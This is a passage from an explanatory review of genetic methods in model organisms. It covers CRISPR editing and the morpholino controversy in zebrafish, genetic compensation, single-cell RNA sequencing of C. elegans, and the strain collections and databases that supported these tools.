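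Feeding is still the most common way to deliver double-stranded RNA to worms, and laboratories use it for large screens and for a quick first look at a single gene. It has an advantage over a deletion when the gene is essential, because a worm without the gene may die as an embryo, whereas a researcher can let a normal worm grow up before silencing the gene, or silence it only partly. For most other purposes a mutant is more dependable, since its gene is disabled in every cell, including the neurons, and stays disabled in its descendants. Timmons and colleagues wrote in 2001 that RNA interference could add to the study of mutants but not replace it.

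## CRISPR: exact edits and a check on earlier results

RNA interference often silences a gene only partly. Researchers have to alter the DNA to disable a gene completely or change a single letter of it, and CRISPR made such edits cheap. Gene editing also let zebrafish researchers recheck more than a decade of results from another silencing method, and many did not hold up.

### How Cas9 cuts a chosen site

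CRISPR comes from a bacterial defence against viruses. Bacteria store short pieces of DNA from viruses that have infected them, copy the pieces into RNA, and use the RNA to guide an enzyme that cuts matching viral DNA. In 2012 Jinek and colleagues showed that a single artificial RNA can direct one of these enzymes, Cas9, to a chosen sequence. *Functional genetics for all* (Gilles and Averof, 2014) describes how this works.

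One part of the guide RNA attaches to Cas9, and the researcher chooses the other 20 letters. Cas9 cuts only where these letters pair with the DNA and the next three letters are any letter followed by two Gs. For example, to cut a gene containing GATTACAGCTTGCATCCAGTCGG, the guide would carry the first 20 letters, which are followed by the required pattern, CGG. Cas9 then cuts both strands three letters before the CGG, leaving GATTACAGCTTGCATCC on one side and AGTCGG on the other. Two Gs in a row occur by chance at about one position in 16 on each strand, so most genes contain many possible sites. Cas9 may also cut similar sequences elsewhere in the genome.

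The cell usually repairs the cut by joining the broken ends, and it often loses or adds a few DNA letters. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, called codons, so losing one, two or four letters changes every later codon and usually creates a stop codon soon afterwards, which breaks the gene. Losing exactly three letters may remove only one amino acid. The researcher can't choose the outcome, but can sequence the offspring and keep those with a damaging change.

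A cell can also repair the cut by copying a matching piece of DNA. If the researcher supplies DNA that matches both sides of the cut and has a chosen change in the middle, the cell may copy the change into its own gene. This happens less often than a repair that breaks the gene. With TALENs, an earlier type of programmable cutter, 30% to 100% of injected animals had offspring with a broken gene, while 1% to 10% had offspring with a chosen insertion. CRISPR is about as efficient but easier to adapt, because Cas9 only needs a new guide RNA for each site. TALENs are proteins that recognise DNA themselves, so a laboratory has to build new ones for each site.

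### What each organism gained

Without a cut, only about one in a thousand to one in ten million of the cells that receive a piece of DNA swap it into a matching gene. A yeast laboratory can grow millions of cells and pick out the rare successes, but this is impractical with fish. A cut in the right place makes the swap 100 to 10,000 times as likely.

| Organism | Before programmable cutters | What editing added |
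|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Deletions, tags and single-letter changes at chosen places | Mainly speed |
| Worm | Random mutants, searches of large populations for a deletion, RNA interference | Chosen changes that are present in every cell, including neurons |
| Fly | Random mutants, RNA interference, laborious replacement of chosen genes | Routine changes to chosen genes |
| Zebrafish | Random mutants, morpholinos | A practical way to disable a chosen gene permanently |

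Laboratories could already disable a chosen zebrafish gene with TALENs in 2011, so some of the credit belongs to earlier gene-cutting tools. CRISPR made it practical to do this for many genes. In *CRISPR-based functional genomics tools in vertebrate models*, Varshney and Burgess (2025) describe their own early project, which targeted 162 sites in 83 zebrafish genes and produced mutations at 99% of those sites.

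### Single letters, tags and family trees

Doctors who sequence patients' DNA find many single-letter differences they can't interpret. According to Varshney and Burgess, such variants are found 2.5 times as often as interpretable ones, and one study found that only 7.7% were reclassified over ten years. Silencing a gene can't show whether one altered letter matters, because it removes both the normal and the altered message. With CRISPR, researchers can put the same change into the corresponding fish or mouse gene. Newer tools called base editors convert one letter into another without cutting both DNA strands.

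Researchers can also add a tag, such as GFP, to an animal's gene at its natural location, as yeast biologists could already do. This avoids the odd results that an extra copy elsewhere in the genome can cause, but inserting DNA can introduce other errors. One zebrafish line was missing the end of a chromosome beyond the inserted DNA, and a commonly used insertion method often leaves errors at both edges of the insert. Researchers have no agreed standard for checking the surrounding DNA.

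CRISPR can also record which cells descend from which. In 2016 McKenna and colleagues gave zebrafish a stretch of DNA with ten target sites and injected one-cell embryos with Cas9 and the matching guides. As the embryo grew, its cells acquired different small scars at these sites and passed them on to their descendants. A scarred site usually no longer matches its guide, so the scar is permanent.

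Suppose cells A and B have lost the same two letters at site 1, while C and D have lost the same five at site 3. A also has an extra letter at site 6. The simplest explanation is that A and B share an ancestor that C and D do not, and that A gained its extra letter after its line separated from B's. The method can go wrong if the same scar arises twice by chance, or if one large deletion removes several sites and their scars.

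The team recovered thousands of different mutations from adult organs. *High-throughput dense reconstruction of cell lineages* reports that these mutations reproduced known relationships between tissues and revealed widespread clonal dominance, meaning that a few early cells had produced a large share of an organ's cells. Sulston and his colleagues had traced the worm's lineage by eye, but its adult body has only 959 cells, and nobody had a complete tree for any more complex model organism (Shapiro, *On the journey from nematode to human, scientists dive by the zebrafish*, 2018). Older methods could mark a cell and its descendants at one moment but could not reconstruct a detailed tree over time (*Expanding the CRISPR Toolbox in Zebrafish for Studying Development and Disease*, 2019). CRISPR lineage tracing was a new kind of measurement in a well-studied animal, so it is a clearer case of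 reopening than most gene knockouts. Later versions let researchers start the cutting at a chosen stage of development, including in mice (*CRISPR Technology and Its Emerging Applications*, 2025).

### Defects that disappeared

Before they could edit genes, zebrafish researchers mostly silenced them with morpholinos, synthetic molecules that bind to a gene's messenger RNA. A morpholino injected into a one-cell embryo stops the cell from making the gene's protein or from processing the message correctly. *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017) says researchers quickly adopted the method in the early 2000s because it reproduced the defects of well-studied mutants. They then used it on genes that no screen had found.

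In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) reported that fish with a disabled *pak4* gene were healthy and fertile. Their earlier work with morpholinos had suggested that embryos needed the gene. That result had even passed a rescue test, in which researchers add RNA for the silenced gene and see whether it repairs the defect.

Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, found more cases like *pak4*. They mutated more than 20 genes, but few of the mutations disrupted the embryo. For ten genes, the mutants lacked the defects that other researchers had reported in morphants (embryos injected with morpholinos). The team also compared published morphant defects with a large collection of mutants from the Sanger Institute, and about 80% of the defects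 were absent in the mutants.

Even if fewer than half of morpholinos are toxic, 80% of the defects reported with them can be false. If embryos need only ten of 100 untested genes, and morpholinos reveal all ten but also cause false defects for 40 of the other 90, researchers will report 50 defects, 40 of them false. Tests on well-studied mutants would not reveal the problem, because disabling the genes in those mutants does cause defects.

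One way to detect a false result is to inject the morpholino into a mutant that already lacks the gene, because any defect the morpholino adds cannot come from losing that gene. Kok and colleagues did this for *megamind*, a gene that produces a long RNA instead of a protein. The mutants' brains developed normally, but the morpholino caused defects unrelated to the gene. The dose was 20 nanograms, whereas the 2017 guidelines advise extra caution above 5.

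Kok and colleagues recommended that mutants become the standard for judging what a zebrafish gene does, and that researchers use morpholinos as a supplement after showing that they reproduce the mutant's defect. Blum, De Robertis and colleagues (2015) were not ready to demote the method. In *Morpholinos*, they pointed out that developmental biologists had used it to make key discoveries for more than 15 years.

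### When a mutant looks healthier than it should

A healthy mutant can also be misleading. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) studied *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels. Morphants had severe vessel defects. The team also used TALENs to remove four letters from the gene, so that its protein would end after 77 amino acids instead of 277. Apart from brain bleeding in fewer than 5% of them, these mutants looked normal and grew into fertile adults.

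To find out whether the morpholino was simply toxic, the researchers crossed fish that each had one damaged copy of *egfl7*. A quarter of the offspring should inherit two normal copies, half one of each, and a quarter two damaged copies. The team injected the embryos, picked out those with vessel defects, and determined which copies they had. If the defects had nothing to do with *egfl7*, the affected embryos should have shown the same proportions.

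| Affected embryos | Two normal copies | One damaged | Two damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected among 32 if *egfl7* is irrelevant | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Found, 1 nanogram | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Expected among 42 if *egfl7* is irrelevant | 10.5 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Found, 0.5 nanograms | 21 | 20 | 1 |

Mutants were much less sensitive to the morpholino, so most of the defects did come from silencing *egfl7*. A few mutants were still affected, which suggests some toxicity, particularly at the higher dose. At 2 nanograms, the morpholino also activated the gene *p53*, a common sign of unintended effects.

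The team next looked for something that protected the mutants. Of more than 6,000 proteins, only Emilin3a differed significantly between mutants and normal fish, and the mutants had more than five times as much of it. Emilin3a shares an important section with the protein that *egfl7* encodes. Morphants had no such increase, and injecting them with RNA for emilin proteins repaired the circulation in many of them. The researchers also silenced *egfl7* with a Cas9 that binds DNA without cutting it, and these fish again had vessel defects and no rise in emilins.

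El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, traced this response to the destruction of the mutant gene's messenger RNA. They studied mutations in six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes. Supplying normal mRNA to four of the fish mutants did not stop related genes from becoming more active, so the missing protein was not the trigger. Cells usually destroy mRNA that has an early stop codon, and interfering with this destruction weakened or abolished the response. Injecting normal embryos with RNA that cells rapidly destroy also started the response, but injecting a version that resists destruction did not.

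In three mouse cell types, at least 50% of genes with sequences similar to the damaged gene's messenger RNA became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes.

If the damaged message triggers compensation, a mutant that makes no message should show little or no compensation. El-Brolosy and colleagues tested this prediction by using CRISPR to delete either the promoter or the whole gene. Fish without any *egfl7* had pronounced vessel defects, and their emilin genes rose less than in the four-letter mutants. The original morpholino result for this gene had been essentially right. Deleting all of a second gene slowed blood circulation, and deleting only the promoter of a third gave fish a misshapen heart. Fish with smaller mutations in these two genes had not shown these defects.

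### What remains disputed

Nobody knows how much of the 80% gap is due to compensation. It can explain a discrepancy, as it did for *egfl7*, but researchers have to check each gene. In *HoxB-derived hoxba and hoxbb clusters are essential for the anterior–posterior positioning* (2025), a team studied fish that already lacked a group of genes involved in placing the fins. Deleting another entire gene, *hoxb5b*, left 3 of 120 embryos from the cross without pectoral fins, but a small mutation in that gene did not have this effect. Simple inheritance would predict seven or eight finless embryos, though some of the other embryos had shortened fins.

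Other healthy mutants don't fit this explanation. *Systematic Disruption of Zebrafish Fibrillin Genes Identifies a Translational Zebrafish Model* (2026) reports that fish destroy the mutant *fbn1* message without making related genes more active, so destroying a message is not always enough to start the response. Similarly, *Met regulates endoderm migration in zebrafish* (2026) found no increase in *hgfb* when *hgfa* was damaged.

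Mothers can also prevent a defect from appearing in mutant embryos by supplying normal messenger RNA in the egg. A morpholino can block this RNA, but a mutation in the embryo's own genes leaves it intact. *Impact of maternal compensation on developmental phenotypes in a zebrafish model* (Flannery, Mowla and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a gene linked to muscular dystrophy. A mutation may also fail to cause the defect because it leaves the gene partly working. *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* (Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues, 2020) tests a morpholino by editing only the place where it binds, without disabling the gene. If the morpholino still produces the defect in edited embryos, it must be doing so in some way other than blocking that gene.

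The mechanism of compensation is also unsettled. In *PTC-bearing mRNA elicits a genetic compensation response via Upf3a and COMPASS components* (2019), Ma, Zhu and colleagues emphasised the protein Upf3a, while El-Brolosy and colleagues found that compensation in fish required a related protein, Upf1. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025) says that what triggers the response is still debated. In *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026), El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues used CRISPR to disable genes across the genome of mouse cells and identified a protein, ILF3, that links the destruction of a messenger RNA to the activation of related genes. They also found RNA fragments that can start the response when added to cells.

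Researchers have reported compensation in worms, mice and human cells as well as fish. A healthy mutant with a small mutation is therefore weaker evidence than it once seemed that an animal can manage without the gene. *Zebrafish and CRISPR* (2026) advises comparing such a mutant with a second one that has a larger deletion.

### Screens in whole animals

Breeding zebrafish with both copies of a gene disabled takes about six months, according to *Gene Identification for Ocular Congenital Cranial Motor Neuron Disorders Using Human Sequencing* (2025). For screens, researchers increasingly study the injected fish rather than their descendants. They often use three guides against the same gene, because the repair after a single cut may leave the gene working. If each guide always cuts and a third of repairs are harmless, one guide would disable both copies in (2/3)², or 44%, of cells. Three guides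 would do so in about (26/27)², or 93%. In practice, earlier studies reported the effects of complete gene loss in more than 90% of embryos, with toxicity in fewer than 18%.

Varshney and Burgess list screens that tested 254 genes for roles in the regrowth of hair cells and other tissues, more than 300 for roles in the loss and repair of the retina, and 132 related to schizophrenia. These screens are much narrower than the worm surveys of nearly every gene because researchers choose genes they already suspect of a role. Work in 2026 has focused on measuring effects more precisely. *Spatiotemporal coordination of Slit-Robo repulsion and neurturin-Gfrα attraction guides multipolar migration* used automated imaging of fish in 96-well plates to look for genes that guide cells in the developing retina, and *A quantitative in vivo CRISPR-imaging platform identifies regulators of hyperplastic and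 hypertrophic* screened for genes that shape fat tissue.

Mouse researchers have tested far more genes by treating each cell as a separate experiment. One team delivered guides against more than 13,000 genes to a single mouse liver and identified genes that liver cells need. This method works for effects visible in individual cells, but it can't show how losing a gene in every cell would change the animal.

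It is unclear whether studying injected fish avoids compensation. *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish* argues for using injected fish because an established mutant line had compensated for its missing gene. Yet Rossi and colleagues had already seen emilin genes become more active in embryos injected with TALENs. *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype* found the same small heads in injected fish and the mutant line, so choosing one over the other made little difference to that result.

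### Leaving the old organisms

CRISPR renewed research on zebrafish, but it also made other species easier to study. Nery, Daros and colleagues (2026) explain in *From few to many* that earlier methods had largely confined gene editing to established model organisms. By 2014 researchers had used CRISPR in silkmoths, monkeys and the axolotl, a salamander.

For decades, each new resource had encouraged biologists to stay with the same few species. In the forum by Russell and colleagues, Marshall recalls that once the yeast, fly and worm genomes were available, it made even less sense to work on anything else. Cheap sequencing weakened this advantage by making it easier to get the gene sequences that laboratories need to design guide RNAs for other species. When genome centres declined to sequence *Stentor*, a giant single-celled organism that regenerates when cut in half, Marshall's group and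 its collaborators did it themselves.

The arrival of new species does not prove that the old ones lost researchers, because the whole field may have grown. But some of the new species suit questions that can't be studied in a worm or fly, even with better tools. Marshall points out that none of the standard organisms was especially good at regenerating, so biologists now have a good reason to choose an axolotl if they want to know how a limb grows back.

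## Single-cell methods: measuring each cell separately

With GFP, RNA interference and CRISPR, biologists could study almost any gene in a well-known animal, but usually only one at a time. They could measure thousands of genes together by sequencing an animal's messenger RNA, though for years this meant grinding up whole worms and pooling the RNA from all their cells. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the same genes in each cell separately.

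### What a pooled sample hides

Suppose an animal has 100 cells. One gene has 10 messenger RNAs in every cell, while another has 1,000 in a single neuron and none elsewhere. Both genes total 1,000, so pooling the cells gives the same reading for each. Pooling also hides which genes are active in the same cells. If two genes are each active in half the cells, the totals can't show whether it is the same half.

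Biologists could partly avoid hiding differences between cells by making one type of cell glow with GFP, sorting out the glowing cells by machine and pooling only those, but even similar cells can differ. An earlier team had pooled neurons from worms of each age and found many genes whose activity changes as the worm grows, partly under the control of *lin-4*, the first known microRNA gene. *A gene expression atlas of a juvenile nervous system* (2025) reports thousands more such genes after measuring the neurons separately. Pooling could have missed many of them because their activity changed in only a few neurons.

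### Two rounds of barcodes

Researchers can keep cells apart by putting each one in its own tube or droplet, but the cost then rises in proportion to the number of cells. In *Comprehensive single-cell transcriptional profiling of a multicellular organism*, Cao, Packer and colleagues (2017) used a method called combinatorial indexing, in which the cell serves as its own container for most of the process.

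The researchers first treat the cells with methanol, which preserves them and makes them leaky enough for chemicals to enter. They divide the cells among the 96 small wells of a plate, with many cells in each. An enzyme copies the messenger RNA inside each cell into DNA, and every copy begins with a barcode, a short sequence that identifies the well. The researchers then mix all the cells together and put a few into each well of a new plate. There they break the cells open and add a second barcode for the new well. Finally they sequence all the DNA together.

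A fragment with first barcode 12 and second barcode 57 came from a cell that had been in well 12 and then in well 57. Software groups all the fragments with that pair and treats them as coming from one cell. Each copy also carries a random eight-letter tag, so the software can count duplicates of the same original copy only once.

Two cells sometimes pass through the same two wells and get the same pair of barcodes. The software would then merge them into one, which might look like a new cell type. Suppose there are 96 first barcodes and 10 cells in each second-round well. For any given cell, each of the other nine in its well has a 95 in 96 chance of carrying a different first barcode. The chance that all nine differ from it is (95/96)⁹, or 91%, so about 9% of cells share their pair with another. With 384 first barcodes, this falls to 2.3%.

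Cao and colleagues measured this error by mixing human and mouse cells. Of 294 apparent cells, five contained substantial RNA from both species. The test could not detect two human cells or two mouse cells that shared the same barcodes. These pairs should be about as common as mixed ones, so the true rate was probably closer to 3% than to 2%.

The rate may have been higher in the main worm experiment, which used 576 first-round barcodes and put about 140 worm cells in each of 960 second-round wells. If every cell had yielded usable RNA, about 21% would have shared a barcode pair with another cell. Only about a third of the cells yielded usable RNA, which would reduce the figure to roughly 7%.

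One person could prepare tens of thousands of cells in two days, at 3 to 20 cents per cell. Further rounds multiply the number of combinations. *Methodologies for Sample Multiplexing and Computational Deconvolution in Single‐Cell Sequencing* (2025) describes a related method that produces more than 21 million combinations in four rounds.

### A survey of the larva

A year before the larval survey, Tintori and colleagues measured single cells from worm embryos of up to 16 cells. EMBL-EBI's *Single-cell transcriptomes of each cell of the C. elegans embryo* lists 219 cells from that study. For the larval survey, Cao and colleagues started with about 150,000 second-stage larvae and obtained 42,035 usable cells. A larva at that stage has 762 body cells, so they sampled each body cell about 50 times on average.

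Software placed cells with similar gene activity close together and divided them into 29 groups. The researchers named each group by finding genes active only in that group and looking up where other biologists had found those genes active. After dividing the neurons further, they had average gene activity profiles for 27 cell types.

Some groups matched a single neuron in each worm. Two such neurons, the left and right ASE, detect tastes and look like mirror images, but the expression of 44 genes differed more than threefold between them. This mostly confirmed earlier work by another laboratory, which had used a tagged protein to extract RNA from each of the two neurons and found a similar pattern. The team also found differences that large in 136 genes between AWA and ASG, sister neurons that arise when one embryonic cell divides.

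The first experiment captured no gut cells. The sorting machine selected cells by their DNA content, and it had probably discarded the worm's gut cells because they carry extra copies of the genome. The team knew that every larva has a gut, so it noticed the gap and recovered 511 gut cells in a second experiment. Researchers studying a less familiar animal might not have known that anything was missing.

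Two years later, some of the same researchers reanalysed the larval data and identified 118 cell types, more than twice as many as in their first report. The measurements had not changed, so the first count depended partly on how the team had grouped and labelled the cells.

### Matching embryo cells to Sulston's lineage

Separating an embryo into single cells destroys the evidence of which cell came from which. Software can try to reconstruct the family tree by linking cells with similar gene activity, but related cells are not always similar. The worm C. elegans was unusually well suited to this work because Sulston and his colleagues had already worked out its lineage by following every division through a microscope.

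Packer, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *A lineage-resolved molecular atlas of C. elegans embryogenesis at single-cell resolution*, measured 86,024 embryo cells and matched most of them to places in that tree. They used movies of living embryos in which fluorescent reporters showed which cells had each of 251 genes active. The gene *ceh-51* is active only in descendants of a cell called MS, which produces muscle and part of the feeding organ. Any group of early cells with active *ceh-51* therefore belonged to that branch. Within it, *pha-4* marked the front granddaughters of MS and *hnd-1* the rear ones. The team repeated this reasoning down the tree until it had 502 distinct labels, which covered 1,068 (87%) of the 1,228 branches that don't end in cell death.

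The researchers also used the tree to catch mistakes that the software alone would have made. For example, two pairs of cousins appeared to be sisters, and some daughters appeared unconnected to their parents because their gene activity had changed abruptly. Without Sulston's lineage, the researchers could still have measured the RNA and recognised many mature cell types, but they could not have reliably identified sister cells.

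With the correct pairs, the team could study how sister cells become different. One way is for the parent to switch on genes characteristic of both daughters, and then each daughter keeps only some of them active. For instance, the parent of one group of sensory neurons has both *hlh-3* and *ceh-43* switched on, and one daughter keeps *hlh-3* active while the other keeps *ceh-43*. Biologists had already seen this pattern, called multilineage priming, in several animals. The new result was its frequency, 52% of the 172 divisions for which the team had data on a parent and two different daughters.

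Packer and colleagues also measured how well ancestry predicts gene activity in the branch that produces most of the worm's skin and nervous system. By a statistic similar to R², ancestry explained 55% of the variation at about the 200-cell stage but only 18% after the final divisions. By then, sister cells often had different functions, while cells from distant branches had come to resemble each other because they shared a function. Muscle cells, however, still differed according to the branch they came from.

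In 2015, a laboratory could study sister cells one reporter at a time, and the 251 movies show how far that approach had gone. But the worm has about 20,000 genes, and some of the parent cells exist for less than an hour, so purifying each kind of cell for a pooled measurement was impractical. By the year-before test, single-cell sequencing reopened the question of how sister cells diverge across the whole embryo, but not the question of how they differ in any one well-chosen gene.

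### What makes each neuron type distinct

The worm's wiring diagram divides its 302 neurons into 118 classes by their shape and connections. A consortium called CeNGEN set out to learn which genes each class uses. Its first sample, taken from worms in which every neuron glowed, contained few or no cells from many classes. The team therefore sorted cells from a series of strains in which different sets of neurons glowed. *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* (Taylor, Santpere and colleagues, 2021) reports the gene activity of 70,296 neurons from worms in the last larval stage.

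Known marker genes identified most groups. One small group had none, but the gene *C39H7.2* was active only there. In worms with colour-coded neurons, a GFP reporter for this gene glowed only in LUA, a pair of neurons in the tail.

All 118 classes appeared in the data, and ten of them split into subtypes, for a total of 128 neuron types. Much of this confirmed older work. Biologists already knew that the subtypes differed in their connections, and that two pairs of neurons, ASE and AWC, differed between left and right. No other pairs did.

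The comparison across all the neuron types was new. The worm has 141 genes for neuropeptides, which can carry signals between neurons without synapses. Each type uses about 23 of these genes on average, along with about 36 genes for neuropeptide receptors, and no two types have the same combination. These unique combinations are only limited evidence that the types differ, because the team estimates that about 14% of the genes it counts as active in a neuron type are not. A list of 23 would then contain about three errors, so even two identical types would probably get different lists. Better evidence comes from genes restricted to one type, such as *flp-1*, which appeared only in a neuron called AVK. The researchers confirmed this by using CRISPR to add a fluorescent reporter to the gene itself.

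If we know which neurons make a neuropeptide and which have its receptor, we can work out where its signals could travel. In 2023 Ripoll-Sanchez and colleagues used Taylor and colleagues' data to map the neuropeptide connections across the worm's nervous system.

### What single-cell data miss

A cell contains little RNA, and sequencing captures only part of it. Taylor and colleagues detected a median of 363 genes per neuron, although they estimate that an average neuron type uses about 6,550. They had to combine many cells of the same type to get a reasonably complete list of its active genes. Suppose a gene is active in every cell of a type, but the method detects it in only 5% of them. With 12 cells, the number collected for a neuron called M4, the chance of seeing the gene at least once is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 352 cells, the median for all types, seeing it at least once is almost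 certain. Using the cutoff they chose, the team detected about 81% of the genes that reliable reporters had shown to be active.

Combining cells brings back a smaller version of the pooling problem, because researchers first have to decide which cells belong together. The DD and VD neurons, two classes that control movement, formed a single group even though biologists already knew of genes that differ between them. Taylor and colleagues then purified each class and sequenced its pooled RNA. They found differences between the two classes, but fewer than between any other pair of the eight neuron types they compared this way.

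Pooled RNA was also better for detecting differences in splicing, the way a cell joins up a message after removing its introns. The single-cell method mostly reads one end of each message and misses these differences. The pooled samples showed 111 splicing differences among the eight types.

Taking an animal apart can damage cells or leave some stuck together. Packer and colleagues failed to identify 12 of the 14 neuron types in the embryo's feeding organ. They found neuron genes weakly active in a group of muscle cells from the same organ, which suggests that the neurons had stayed attached to the muscle. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by sequencing only the nuclei, which are easier to extract from tough tissue. *Aging atlas reveals cell-type-specific effects of pro-longevity strategies* (2024) did this with 241,969 nuclei from adult worms. But nuclei contain only some of a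 cell's messenger RNA.

*Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience* (2026) points out that separating cells also loses the record of where each one was in the body. This matters less in the worm than in most animals, because anyone who can identify a neuron can look up its position. It matters more for cells that look alike but lie in different places. In *Whole-organism spatial transcriptomics at single-cell resolution in C. elegans*, Aguirre, Wan and colleagues (2026) measure gene activity in intact worms, which keeps every cell in place.

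### From one worm to flies and other worms

The fruit fly got a similar resource in 2022, when Li, Janssens and colleagues published the Fly Cell Atlas. They sequenced about 580,000 nuclei from adult flies rather than whole cells, partly because many fly cells are difficult to extract intact from beneath the hard outer layer. Specialists in different tissues helped label more than 250 cell types. The fly has no complete lineage like Sulston's, so the atlas describes the adult's cells without tracing each one back to the egg.

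Worm researchers have since begun to compare species. *C. elegans* and its relative *C. briggsae* separated about 20 million years ago but still have almost the same cells, produced by almost the same divisions. Christopher Large and colleagues measured gene activity in embryos of both, from the 28-cell stage until most cells were nearly mature. *Lineage-resolved analysis of embryonic gene expression evolution in C. elegans and C. briggsae* (2025) reports that the overall patterns were very similar, although thousands of genes were active in different cell types in the two species. Gene activity had changed more in neurons than in the gut or the cells that produce eggs and sperm.

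Earlier methods let researchers compare a few reporters in the two species, but not thousands of genes in matching cells. Researchers still don't know why the changes happened. John Murray, one of the study's senior authors, said in the University of Washington's *Two transparent worms shed light on evolution* that they might be adaptations or might have accumulated by chance. His colleague Junhyong Kim said the study's other surprise was that the changes seemed not to affect the worms' body plan.

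A second comparison added a third species, *C. tropicalis*, and used larvae instead of embryos. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* (2025) covers 59,338 neurons and finds at least 112 of the 118 classes in each species. The genes that specify a neuron's identity had changed little, while those it uses to communicate had changed more. *Evaluating beta-tubulin variants as predictors of benzimidazole resistance across Caenorhabditis nematodes* (2026) uses both comparisons to check whether the genes involved in resistance to a common class of deworming drugs are active in the same cells in different worm species.

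## What had to be in place before a tool paid off

A new tool rarely renewed research on an organism by itself. Researchers also relied on mutants that others had frozen decades earlier, images from old projects, shared databases and other tools. It is harder to tell which were necessary and which only helped.

### Frozen mutants

The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center stores worm strains and sends them to researchers and teachers on request. It opened in 1979 and filled 15 requests in its first year. According to Ambros and colleagues, it now holds more than 27,000 strains and fills about 30,000 requests a year with a staff of six. Horvitz's laboratory contributed 917 of the strains, which others have requested more than 40,000 times. Worms that have spent over 40 years in liquid nitrogen are still viable, so researchers can thaw an old mutant when a later finding makes it interesting.

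Some mutants went unexplained for a long time. After John White joined Brenner's group in 1969, the group examined about 30 mutants that moved badly. Worms with a faulty *unc-4* gene swim forwards normally, but curl up instead of reversing when touched on the head. White traced their neurons in electron microscope images and found that some neurons for backward movement received signals meant for forward movement. He could not say why, because nobody knew what the gene's protein did. David Miller later isolated the gene and found that its protein controls the activity of other genes. The wiring and its explanation were published together in 1992. Emmons reports that similar results for two other mutants, *unc-30* and *unc-55*, were still being published in 2015. *Nature* had rejected the original papers on both.

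Planarians, flatworms that can regrow a missing brain, show how much a tool can do without a collection of mutants. *Planarian RNAi knockdown* explains that permanently disabling a gene is very difficult in these animals, partly because asexual planarians reproduce by splitting in two and regrowing. But RNA interference works well in them. Members of a laboratory upstairs from Andrew Fire's in Baltimore recall in *Q&A: What is regeneration, and why look to planarians for answers?* that they tried it in 1998. It became the main way to study planarian genes. In *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration*, researchers silenced 326 genes and found 30 that planarians need to regrow a brain of normal size.

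Some tools therefore don't require stored mutants. With RNA interference or CRISPR, researchers can start from a gene's sequence and disrupt the gene. They need the old mutants when, like Miller, they want to explain an odd trait that someone has already found.

### Old images

Brenner's group and its colleagues took hundreds of thousands of electron microscope images of worms in the 1970s and 1980s. White thought researchers could still learn a lot from them, and shipped the collection in eleven crates to WormAtlas, an online atlas of worm anatomy. The crates also held notes, the original slices and some preserved worms that nobody had sliced yet. An online database now contains more than 80,000 of the images, from about 100 specimens.

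The wiring diagram of the male worm's tail came from such images. Donna Albertson began tracing the wiring in the 1970s but did not finish. In 1999 Emmons and others began planning a second attempt with the same images, most of which Albertson had already marked with coloured pens. They scanned the images and traced the neurons on a computer. This took two years once the software was ready, whereas the worm's first wiring diagram had taken 15. The finished tail circuit, published in 2012, nearly doubled the number of known synapses in the worm. The software also measured the size of each connection, a rough guide to its strength, which helped the team pick out smaller circuits within the network.

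The software mainly made the tracing faster, since a patient team could have finished it by hand. The archive mattered more, because without it Emmons and his colleagues would have had to cut a male worm into a new unbroken series of extremely thin slices, which few people could do.

In the original diagram, White's group had identified some neurons only by class, so the left and right PVC neurons were both listed as "PVC". For *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, other researchers went back to White's laboratory notebooks and images to work out which connections belonged to which side. Later analyses of the images have added many more connections, according to *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization*.

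Old images can't answer every new question. The chemicals that preserved the worms also shrank their nerve fibres and tore some of them apart, and *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* notes that this makes it harder to tell which neurons a synapse connects. *Toward a more accurate 3D atlas of C. elegans neurons* points out that the original wiring diagram also combines parts of five worms, including a larva and a male. The diagram therefore can't show how one worm's wiring differs from another's.

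Several of the tools did not need an archive. With GFP, researchers saw a protein moving back and forth in living *E. coli*, which no collection of still images of dead cells would have shown. Stored data are most useful when the new tool is a better way to analyse them, since a tool that measures something new usually requires new measurements.

### A shared description

WormBase began as the database of the worm genome project and took its present name in 2000. *WormBase 2024* (Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues, 2024) lists 19,984 protein-coding genes. The database links these genes to mutants, RNA interference results, and the cells and life stages in which each gene is active.

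Keeping these links correct takes continual work. A clone from the Cambridge RNA interference library, for example, matches a fixed stretch of DNA, but biologists keep revising where genes begin and end. So WormBase staff have rechecked which gene each clone matches with each new release. Otherwise, someone consulting a result from 2003 might attribute it to the wrong gene.

A well-described organism also lets researchers test a new tool on questions they can already answer. Chalfie checked GFP against earlier antibody results, and Kamath and colleagues checked their screen against genes with known mutants. *How molecular techniques are developed from natural systems* (Ronai, 2023) explains that Fire and Mello did the same on a smaller scale, trying double-stranded RNA on genes whose loss was already known to have an obvious effect. In an unfamiliar animal, it would have been much harder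 to tell a discovery from a fault in the method.

Researchers can work with a less complete description, but they learn less. The Fly Cell Atlas team, for example, had no cell lineage like the worm's, so they could not trace the adult fly's cells back to the egg.

These databases are expensive to maintain. WormBase's funding has fallen to less than half its 2010 level, even before adjusting for inflation, and its staff are moving it onto a system shared with the databases for yeast, flies, zebrafish, mice and rats. The Cambridge team that does much of the work on FlyBase, the fruit fly database, lost its funding from the US National Institutes of Health. The team has asked laboratories to contribute £200 or $250 a year for each fly researcher, and warns that without the money the database will become "frozen" and gradually less useful.

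### Where the tools came from

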